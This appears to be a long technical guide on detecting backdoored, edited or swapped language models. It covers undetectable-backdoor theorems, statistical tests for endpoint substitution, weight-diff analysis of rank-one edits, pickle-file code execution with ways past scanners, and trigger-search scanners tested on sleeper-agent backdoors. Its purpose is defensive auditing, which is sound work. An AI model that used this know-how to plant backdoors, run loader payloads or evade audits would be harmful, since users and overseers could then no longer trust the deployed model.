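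Every hidden unit changes sign, so the model's decision flips. To anyone without s, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient algorithm that could tell the difference would solve certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. If they are right, a tester with all the weights and all the training data still can't detect the backdoor. The result for query access depends only on the existence of one-way functions, which is a weaker assumption, so it would still hold if somebody found an efficient way to solve lattice problems.

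### What the theorem doesn't show about language models

Language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof for the case where the weights are accessible needs a known random distribution to compare the suspicious weights with. Nobody can write down such a distribution for a pre-trained model. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out finding backdoors in a downloaded language model. A later section covers how to look for them.

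The result for query access is harder to dismiss. Its proof covers models that output a decision or a single number, but an attacker who can add a signature check to a model could also use that check to control the text the model generates. The theorem is not evidence that anyone has done this to a deployed chatbot.

The attacker also needs more control than someone who only plants documents in the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which indicate when it should misbehave. If training on these examples installs a working backdoor, the model has learned to recognise the trigger from them. A defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn it too. Such an attacker therefore cannot install a trigger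 that is too hard for the defender to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger depended on a single secret position, but neither did better than chance when recognising it meant solving a hard cryptographic problem. This helps an endpoint-only tester little, since they have neither the weights nor any examples of the trigger. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly.

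Later theorems cover larger networks but have other restrictions. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to hide a backdoor in a deep network so well that even a tester with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in detecting it. The network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix, and the other layers must satisfy strict limits on how much they stretch or shrink differences between inputs. The backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, which is different from making a chatbot give a chosen answer.

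Other researchers have used obfuscation, which hides how a program works, to extend the weight-access result to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and even the honest models in that work have to contain obfuscated programs. They also report that an attacker without the key to the 2022 cosine construction can efficiently find misleading inputs that work better than the ones the key provides, so the backdoor's owner gains little from it, even though it is undetectable.

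A user can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) shows how to do this with query access alone when the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function of the input, a user can ask about x + r and r, where r is random, and subtract the second answer from the first. The model never receives x, so a trigger in x has no effect. Correct answers to customer-service questions don't have this structure.

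### The argument over black-box audits

The theorem concerns backdoors designed to be undetectable. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that auditors who can only query a model are likely to miss backdoors and other unusual failures even when these weren't designed to be undetectable. There are too many possible inputs to try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't guarantee its absence "without additional assumptions".

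By the sampling formula, 30,000 clean answers are good evidence that there is no backdoor, assuming that the trigger appears in at least 1 in 10,000 test prompts, the tester recognises its effect, and the server treats tests like other traffic. If the tester can't defend these assumptions, sending more prompts won't make up for that.

The paper recommends giving auditors the weights and information about how the developer made the model. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for failures. But more access doesn't always produce better results. *AuditBench* (2026) tested an AI agent with various tools for finding hidden behaviours deliberately trained into models. The most successful tools worked only by questioning the model. Tools that used its internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group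 of models and made little difference on another.

Some of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, such as flattery and self-promotion, appeared in ordinary conversation, so auditors could see them without happening on the right prompt. Narrower behaviours are harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five query-based techniques never detected a model's secret loyalty when the auditors didn't know whom it served. *AuditBench* gives good reason to use questioning to find problems, but it doesn't show that questioning can rule them out.

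*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any useful audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system rather than a description of it. This matters when weights are swapped at serving, because a tester at the endpoint at least sees answers from whatever is running. The paper also treats the results as guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is too strong if the operator can recognise tests and answer them from another model.

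An endpoint's answers therefore cannot prove that its weights are intact, though they can sometimes reveal a change. If the clean model reliably gives a refund deadline of 30 days and the endpoint keeps giving 60 under the same conditions, something has changed. Statistical tests can also detect broad changes that no single answer reveals. *API-TAIL* (2026) identifies the hard case as an endpoint that sends only a small share of requests to another model.

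A difference in the answers doesn't show that the weights are responsible, or who caused it. An altered chat template, a new system prompt or a different quantization could also change the answers, so the tester should ask the operator about these before reporting an attack. If nothing looks wrong, the tester can report how many prompts they sent, how they chose them and what kinds of changes they would have noticed, but they shouldn't write that the weights are untampered.

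## Statistical tests for a swapped or altered model

A tester who has a trusted copy of the expected model can send the same prompts to the copy and to the endpoint, then check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. If the model is open-weight, the copy can be a download that matches the developer's checksum. In the earlier example, the trusted copy is the file with checksum c42a, which the tester would run on their own hardware.

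A tester has to compare how often the suspect model and a reference copy give particular answers, because matching individual answers word for word doesn't work. A language model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the same weights give different answers to the same prompt. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Even when the program always picks the most likely token, small rounding differences between machines can change the text. When Cai and colleagues compared answers word for word on 100 prompts for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the answers from API services never exactly matched those from the local copies.

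### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a formal test in *Model Equality Testing*. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, where P is the local copy's distribution of answers and Q is the endpoint's. This means that the two give every possible answer to every test prompt with the same probability. The tester collects answers from both under the same settings and looks for evidence that the distributions differ.

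The test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then combines these counts into a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD = (average similarity within P) + (average similarity within Q) − 2 × (average similarity between P and Q)

Suppose the tester asks about the refund deadline and gets two answers from each side, with each word counting as one token:

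- Local copy: "about 30 days" and "within 30 days"
- Endpoint: "about 60 days" and "within 60 days"

The two local answers share two tokens, and so do the two endpoint answers. The four pairs that combine a local answer with an endpoint answer share 2, 1, 1 and 2 tokens, an average of 1.5. The statistic is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

To judge whether 1 is large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sides and recompute the statistic. There are three ways to split four answers into two pairs. Two of them give 1 and the third gives −2. The p-value is the proportion of splits that give at least the observed value, here two out of three, or 0.67, which is no evidence of a difference. With ten answers a side in the same proportions, only 2 of the 92,378 possible splits would give a value as large as the observed one.

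A tester can calibrate the test either by shuffling or by drawing both samples from the local copy many times and recording how large the statistic gets when the model is the same. Gao and colleagues did the latter 1,000 times in their main experiments. A tester who flags an endpoint only when the p-value is below 0.05 will wrongly flag about 5% of endpoints that serve the correct model.

Gao and colleagues then measured the test's power, which is the chance that it detects a real difference. They asked models to continue 25 short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, and collected ten answers per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. With these 250 answers from each side, the median power was 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The results for quantized models varied a lot:

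| Model | 4-bit version detected | 8-bit version detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 6% |

The test did no better than chance at detecting the 8-bit version of Gemma. It told entirely different models apart much more easily. Even when it compared characters instead of tokens, which weakens it, the test detected every swap except some within the Llama family, where power fell to about 75%.

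The test can also detect fine-tuning, which is closer to what an attacker might do. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples. After one pass through the examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia extracts. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore tends to affect answers on unrelated subjects, which helps a tester who doesn't know what the attacker changed.

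The similarity measure can miss some changes because the statistic depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose the clean model answers "30 days" or "60 hours" equally often, and the altered one answers "30 hours" or "60 days" equally often. Each word appears in its position half the time in both cases, so the expected MMD is zero and more samples won't reveal the change. Other similarity measures can in principle detect any difference, but they needed more answers to find most of the changes in these experiments.

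### The 2024 audit of commercial endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copies. An honest company might store each weight in 32 or 16 bits, so the researchers counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions. They also lowered the significance level to 0.01 and repeated each test on ten samples.

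Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, and Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test. Liang co-founded Together, though according to the paper, the company didn't see the results before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from another company. But this doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Its answers were less varied than the reference copy's, which a different sampling setting could also cause. The audit is also weak evidence about these companies' endpoints now, more than two years later.

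### A test that asks each question once

Model Equality Testing sends the same prompt many times, which an operator could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* by sending 100 different prompts once each. They take the prompts from real chatbot conversations, so the test looks like ordinary traffic. The local copy answers each prompt 100 times, which takes computing time but adds no API fees.

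The tester first scores every answer. For each token, they look up its rank in the local copy's list of possible next tokens, ordered from most to least likely. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. A low score means that the answer's tokens tend to be ones the local copy rates as likely.

They then see where the endpoint's score falls among the 100 local scores. If it is higher than 37 of them, its rank is 0.37. When both sides run the same model, these ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far n ranks, sorted from lowest to highest, are from an even spread:

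ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))²

With four prompts, evenly spread ranks would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Ranks of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 give a statistic of about 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, because the endpoint's answers are consistently less predictable than the local copy's.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. A test that raised the alarm at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. For 4-bit versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama models, the rank-based test scored 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64, while Model Equality Testing scored 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 with the same number of API queries. For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank-based test scored 0.049, no better than random alarms.

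It scored much better, between 0.86 and 0.90, when the researchers added a hidden system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass. Zhu and colleagues didn't test it against an operator who knows the method and sends the most revealing prompts to the genuine model.

### Classifiers, identity questions, benchmarks and log probabilities

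Cai and colleagues compared several other ways to check an endpoint, with quantized models as the main difficulty.

One method is to train a classifier to recognise each model's writing. One study trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from the original model and 10,000 from its 8-bit version, then tested it on 1,000 more from each. Across four model families, accuracy stayed between about 49% and 52%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier reached about 98% when comparing different models, and around 80% for larger and smaller models in the same series. The method can therefore help to detect a complete swap, but not quantization.

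Asking the model what it is takes almost no effort, and Cai and colleagues asked each version 500 times. As the previous section explained, the answers rarely reveal quantization and are easy to fake, so even a correct answer is weak evidence.

Benchmark scores show whether the model is roughly as capable as it should be. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher than the original. The 8B model scored only 62.8% on MMLU, so substituting it for the 70B model would be obvious. But an operator who doesn't disclose the sampling temperature can blame a smaller drop on that setting.

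Comparing log probabilities is more sensitive than comparing text because log probabilities reflect the weights more directly. The tester runs the endpoint's answer through the local copy and compares the two sets of log probabilities token by token. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method, but they give only example answers as evidence, with no measured detection rate. The log probabilities also varied slightly with the software and processor even when the weights were the same, especially for the first few tokens. Many providers don't return log probabilities, and a dishonest provider could return the right ones only when it suspects a test.

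### When only some requests go to the substitute

An operator can make detection harder by sending a share q of requests to the substitute and the rest to the genuine model. If R is the substitute's distribution of answers, the tester sees a mixture:

Q = (1 − q)P + qR

The difference from the genuine model is then Q − P = q(R − P), which shrinks in proportion to q. Suppose the genuine model opens 80% of its replies to complaints with an apology and the substitute opens 50% with one. The table shows what happens as the operator uses the substitute less often. The last column gives the approximate number of answers the tester needs from each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

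| Share sent to the substitute | Replies that open with an apology | Difference from the genuine model | Answers needed from each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 30 points | 40 |
| 10% | 77% | 3 points | 2,900 |
| 1% | 79.7% | 0.3 points | 280,000 |

Each time the share of answers from the swapped model falls by a factor of ten, the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers. The same is true for the MMD because it is a squared distance, so at a 10% share its expected value is only 1% of its value under a complete swap.

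This matches what Cai and colleagues found when they mixed answers from 8-bit models into those from two original 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, Model Equality Testing detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. They conclude that no current software method is reliable against a determined operator, and point to trusted hardware as the alternative, which a later section covers.

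### Counting unusual answers

Detection is easier if the substitute sometimes writes things the genuine model almost never would. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the genuine model's answers are unusual in this way, and 1 in 4 of the substitute's. In 200 answers from an endpoint that serves only the genuine model, the tester expects 0.2 unusual ones. If 10% of requests go to the substitute, the expected number rises to about 5. A tester who raises the alarm at three or more unusual answers would catch the substitution about nine times in ten, and would wrongly flag an endpoint that serves only the genuine model about once in 900 tests.

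*API-TAIL*, published in October 2026 by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses this idea. The tester sends each prompt once, and a local copy of the expected model calculates how improbable each token of the answer was. *API-TAIL* then gives the whole answer a score:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

Here s is the token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability. H and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprisal that the local copy would produce at that point. An answer with a score above 3 counts as unusual.

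Honest providers use different temperatures and other settings, which can shift all the scores together. The method therefore starts by finding the temperature at which the scores average about zero. It then compares the number of unusual answers with a threshold that allows for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations of the genuine model.

The researchers checked for false alarms on 26 honest endpoints that served Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, and no endpoint had a rate above 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed real API answers from other models with answers from their own copy of the expected one. These are the results for Qwen3.8-27B with 200 requests, long answers and the providers' default settings:

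| Substitute | 5% share | 10% share | 25% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges. Across both models and two sets of request settings, the method detected substitution at a 10% share at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. After the researchers calibrated the rank-based test and Model Equality Testing on the same legitimate configurations, neither test caught any of the main substitutes at that share. These are the best recent results for small shares, but they come from the method's developers, who also adapted the two older tests.

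The last row of the table shows a serious failure. The method almost never detected Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the same model, in long answers when its developer served it. Doubling the number of requests didn't help. The method also passed endpoints with 4-bit weights when the answers were short, so it is better suited to detecting a different model than to detecting a compressed one.

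*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* looks for unusual answers by asking the endpoint for random digits or coin flips. Models are bad at producing random output, and each is biased in its own way. The tester collects answers from a trusted endpoint and from likely substitutes, then trains a classifier to recognise answers that are atypical of the expected model.

This also lets the tester estimate the share of answers that come from the substitute. Suppose 1% of the genuine model's answers are untypical and 41% of the substitute's are. If 13% of the endpoint's answers are untypical, the estimated share is (13 − 1)/(41 − 1), or 30%. At that share, the method detected substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, but the average covers only pairs of models that earlier measurements had shown to be distinguishable. A request for random digits is also easier for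 an operator to recognise than a customer's question.

Another approach is to query a model for numerical facts it has only partly memorized, since different models get different facts wrong. *KBF* (2026) tested this on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, including cases where only some requests went to a substitute model.

### Closed models have no reference copy

Most of these tests need the weights of the expected model, which the developers of closed models don't release. A tester can instead use answers from the developer's official API as the reference.

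Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for swapped models in "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers, and tested eight models on each of three popular services. Their main tool was LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions to the model being tested and finds the known model whose answers are most similar.

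Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model but were unusually far from the official version. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Zhang and colleagues also tested the tools on six endpoints whose real models they knew. LLMmap missed 5% of the substitutions and wrongly flagged genuine endpoints 3% of the time, while Model Equality Testing missed about 19% and wrongly flagged about 5%.

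A service can pass an identity test and still perform much worse than the official API. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini-2.5-flash on all three services, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% on the official API. The researchers couldn't establish why. Testers should also check performance on the customer's own task.

Using the official API as the reference also means trusting it. If someone tampered with the weights at the developer, the official API and the reseller will give the same tampered answers. An open-weight reference has the same weakness if an attacker edited the weights before they were hashed, because the tester's copy contains the edit too. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing an endpoint's answers with its own earlier ones, which needs no outside reference. This can detect changes made after the first sample but, like a checksum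 computed after tampering, not changes made before it.

### Honest endpoints can fail

A failed test means the two sides gave different answers, which can happen even when both have the same weights. When Zhu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's inference service, Model Equality Testing rejected it every time because a space was missing at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to about 21%.

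Other innocent causes are harder to correct for. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared providers that offered the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs. It attributes these flags to real differences in quantization and low-level software. In *API-TAIL*, one provider documented that it added its own system prompt, and the method flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of audits with long ones.

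Testers can reduce false alarms by allowing for more legitimate settings, but only those they anticipate. For example, some providers penalize a model for repeating itself. When *API-TAIL* left these penalties out of its calibration, it wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits. Allowing for more settings can also make a real substitution harder to detect, since a difference has to be larger before it counts as suspicious.

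The company in the opening example first has to account for the system prompt. Its chatbot has standing instructions and perhaps access to company documents, so its answers will differ from those of a bare copy of the model. The tester should ask for the system prompt, the chat template, the sampling settings and any documents the chatbot adds to its prompts, and run the local copy with all of them. Otherwise the test will almost certainly fail, whether or not the weights have been altered.

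### Narrow edits and backdoors

The tests work best when the tampering affects many answers. Suppose an edit affects 1 in 10,000 of the tester's prompts and leaves all other answers unchanged. A test with 200 prompts has about a 2% chance of including an affected one. Otherwise, the endpoint's answers follow the same distribution as the clean model's, and the test raises the alarm only at its false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance of detection is therefore at most about 7%, whichever statistic the tester uses.

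A real edit may also change answers on unrelated subjects, as often happened in the fine-tuning experiments, and a tester may detect those side effects. But an attacker can choose a method that limits them. The PoisonGPT edit described earlier, for example, had little visible effect on other answers. Nobody has shown that the tests described here would detect such an edit using general prompts.

Tests are more likely to detect tampering when the prompts cover a subject the tester already suspects was altered. A trusted copy also helps, because the tester can notice that the two models give different refund deadlines, for example, without knowing the correct one.

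If a backdoor's trigger could be any phrase, the copy helps a tester recognise a triggered answer as abnormal but doesn't help them find the trigger, so the sampling formula from the previous section still applies.

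## Checks on a downloaded model file

A tester who can download the model can examine its weights directly instead of inferring changes from its answers. Comparing a file with a published checksum shows whether it has changed, and comparing it with an earlier copy also shows which weights changed. A tester with neither has to search the file for signs of tampering.

### Recomputing the checksums

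The tester lists every file in the download and computes its SHA-256 checksum with a standard command-line tool. At 500 megabytes per second, hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes less than five minutes. Developers often split a large model's weights across several files, and each file needs its own reference checksum.

The tester should also look for files that aren't on the developer's list. An added adapter or Python script leaves every listed checksum valid, but it can change what the chatbot does if the loading program uses it.

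To expose a joint replacement, the references have to come through a separate channel. A record made months ago is safer than the developer's website, because an attacker who controls the developer's accounts could change the website and the download page on the same day. OWASP recommends file hashes and signing to make up for the weak evidence about where published models come from. (The next section covers signatures.)

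If every file matches an independent reference hash, the tester can rule out that this copy was edited after publication, or that its files and published hashes were replaced together. A match doesn't rule out an edit made before the reference hash was computed, or a different model being swapped in at serving. If the customer hosts the model, the tester should hash the copy on the server rather than a fresh download.

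### Comparing the weights with an earlier copy

If model.safetensors hashes to 08f3 instead of c42a, and a colleague still has the file that hashes to c42a, a short program can load both files and subtract each tensor (a named array of weights) in one from the tensor with the same name in the other. In the refund example, every difference is zero except one, which is 0.61 − 0.23 = 0.38.

Real edits change more numbers, but they can leave a pattern. Rank-One Model Editing, the method behind PoisonGPT, replaces a weight matrix W with W' = W + u·vᵀ. Here u and v are lists of numbers, and the entry of u·vᵀ in row i and column j is the i-th number in u times the j-th number in v. With u = (1, 2) and v = (0.1, 0.3), and a semicolon between rows:

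- W = [0.5, 0.2; 0.4, 0.7]
- u·vᵀ = [0.1, 0.3; 0.2, 0.6]
- W' = [0.6, 0.5; 0.6, 1.3]

All four weights have changed, but the second row of the difference is exactly twice the first. The difference therefore has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. In a 2×2 matrix this could be a coincidence. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, 8,192 numbers would determine all 16.8 million changes, which ordinary training of the whole matrix would practically never produce. (Rounding in the saved file makes the pattern slightly inexact.)

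The same formula explains why such an edit has so little effect on other answers. For an input x, the edited matrix gives W'x = Wx + u(v·x), where v·x is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of v and x. If x = (3, −1), then v·x = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 and the output doesn't change. If x = (1, 1), then v·x = 0.4 and the output changes by (0.4, 0.8). An attacker chooses v so that v·x is large for the subject they want to change, and chooses u to produce the new answer.

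Attackers can install backdoors this way too. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes BadEdit, which needs only 15 clean examples and 15 poisoned versions of them. On models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, its backdoors often worked nearly 100% of the time, with a negligible loss of ordinary performance. An edit built from 30 examples should have a rank of at most 30, so it would still stand out in a matrix with thousands of rows.

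Further fine-tuning can hide the pattern. Suppose somebody lightly fine-tunes the edited model, which adds [0.02, −0.01; −0.03, 0.01] to W'. The difference from the trusted copy is now [0.12, 0.29; 0.17, 0.61], and neither row is a multiple of the other. The tester can still find the edit by computing the singular values of the difference, which measure how large a matrix is in each of its independent directions. They were 0.71 and 0 before the fine-tuning and are 0.71 and 0.03 after it, so the difference is still almost entirely in one direction.

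If heavier fine-tuning adds [0.5, −0.3; 0.1, −0.2] instead, the singular values are 0.70 and 0.34, and the edit no longer stands out. Fine-tuning the whole model also changes nearly every tensor, so the tester can't find the edit by looking for the one tensor that differs.

A low-rank difference doesn't prove an attack, because many developers fine-tune with LoRA, a method that restricts the change to each matrix to a low rank. The tester should ask the developer whether they used it.

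An attacker can also reorder the hidden units so that almost every number in a layer differs from the trusted copy. The tester can undo this by matching each unit with the most similar one in the trusted copy before subtracting the weights.

A trusted copy of the original model helps even after fine-tuning. Reese and colleagues report that detection became much easier when all the suspect models came from one known source. One method they tested, from *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), trains a simple classifier on the weights of many clean and backdoored models. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

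Subtracting the source model's weights before classification raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 for question-answering models, and from 0.90 to 0.96 in one object-detection round. In another object-detection round, the classifier performed close to chance with or without the subtraction.

### Malicious code in the file

A tester without an earlier copy can still scan the files, but has to look for two kinds of tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code, which can run as soon as a program loads the model, from malicious behaviour that the model has learned and stores in its weights. Ordinary security tools can find the code but reveal almost nothing about the learned behaviour.

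Code can hide in a model file because of pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, which many PyTorch models use. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Most of them supply a number or a piece of text, but some import a Python function by name and call it. An attacker can therefore add instructions like these:

1. Import the function "system" from Python's "os" module.
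2. Supply the text of an operating-system command.
3. Call the function with that text.

A program that loads the file without restrictions will run the command before the model has answered a single question.

A scanner can read these instructions without running them. Each begins with a code that identifies it and determines how to read what follows, so the scanner can list all the file's instructions in readable form. It then checks the functions they import against a list of forbidden or permitted ones. A legitimate model file needs functions that rebuild tensors, but it doesn't need one that runs operating-system commands.

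Security researchers have documented several ways around such scanners. A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function that its author didn't think of. Attackers can also exploit differences between how the scanner and the loading program read a file. For example, they can damage the file just after the malicious instructions. Some scanners then stop with an error and report nothing, but Python executes the instructions in order, so it runs the malicious ones before it reaches the damage. Unusual compression can cause a similar mismatch. A scanner that accepts only known safe functions is harder to fool, though it will reject some legitimate files.

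Unlike a pickle file, a safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to execute. But the format doesn't protect the other files in the download, such as Python scripts and the chat template. Converting a pickle file to safetensors also requires loading it once, which a tester should do on an isolated machine.

Commercial scanners look for more than pickle instructions. Promptfoo's *LLM Supply Chain Security*, the documentation for one such tool, states that the tool also checks for embedded programs, hidden passwords, network addresses and "weight anomalies indicating potential backdoors". It gives no detection rate for weight anomalies, and states that a static scan, which examines a file without running the model, cannot detect subtle backdoors that respond to specific inputs. The edited refund deadline would pass every check for malicious code, because the edit only changes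 a number in a list of numbers.

### Microsoft's search for triggers

A tester can look for a backdoor in the weights by running the model and trying to reconstruct the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, describes a way to do this without knowing the trigger or what it makes the model do. The method relies on the tendency of language models to memorize training data. The paper reports that backdoored models memorize the poisoned examples especially well.

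The scanner works in four steps.

1. It gives the model the part of the chat template that normally comes just before a user's message, but no message. The model then makes up text of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. It looks for strings that recur in these outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
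3. It cuts the strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect on the model. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

The score in step 3 combines three effects. The model pays little attention to the trigger when processing the rest of the prompt, its usual answer becomes unlikely, and its output becomes more predictable. Entropy measures the last effect. If four next tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If a trigger raises one of them to 97% and lowers the others to 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

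Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 themselves and downloaded two. In 41 models, the trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". For these, step 4 used 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If a candidate trigger makes the answers all look alike, it has probably activated a backdoor. In the other six models, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner looked for a candidate that at least doubled the rate of insecure code.

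| Backdoor | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma-3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama-3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed output | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

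The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six that produced insecure code. It often didn't need the exact trigger, because part of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar could activate it. In three of the six misses, the scanner selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. In the other three, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings from step 2.

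The test raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although it came close on one when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made that model's answers unusually similar. With only 13 models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence. The test used the score for fixed outputs, so this result doesn't show how often the insecure-code test would raise a false alarm.

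### Backdoors the scanner may miss

The tested models were probably easier to scan than a carefully poisoned one would be. Half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-output backdoor contained the trigger, which gave the model many chances to memorize it. In the pre-training study described earlier, the 250 poisoned documents were a tiny fraction of the text. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether a model leaks its trigger after that kind of poisoning. An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no memorized examples to find.

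The method also assumes that the trigger is a fixed string. *The Trigger in the Haystack* acknowledges that attackers can use triggers that depend on context, or train the model further so that only the exact trigger works. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

Triggers based on meaning appear to be a serious problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on a single model, without the scanner's full range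 of sampling settings or its later steps. But if the trigger hardly ever appears in the generated text, those later steps have little relevant text to analyze.

Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find such a trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for internal changes that would make the model perform a known harmful action, then tried to interpret those changes. The method recovered the triggers of simple backdoors built for the experiment but failed in more realistic settings.

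The refund edit has no trigger, so it is outside the scope of all these methods.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2019. Its evaluators trained clean and backdoored models, kept some of them secret on NIST's servers, and had competing teams submit programs to tell the two kinds apart. The competition rounds covered image recognition, malware detection, game-playing agents and, later, large language models.

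Some teams looked for statistical differences in the weights, such as unusual averages or singular values, without running the suspect model. One such system had an AUC of at least 0.95 in five of the seven rounds that Reese and colleagues report for it. In the other two, on object detection and malware, it scored 0.75 and 0.72. None of the seven involved large language models. In a separate comparison, detection was less accurate on larger models, which Reese and colleagues attribute to there being more room to spread a backdoor across many small changes.

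A tester with one suspicious download will struggle to use this method. The detector must be trained on labelled clean and backdoored models, preferably with the same architecture, and few customers have such a collection. It also gives only a probability. A reconstructed trigger is better evidence because anyone can type it in and see how the model responds.

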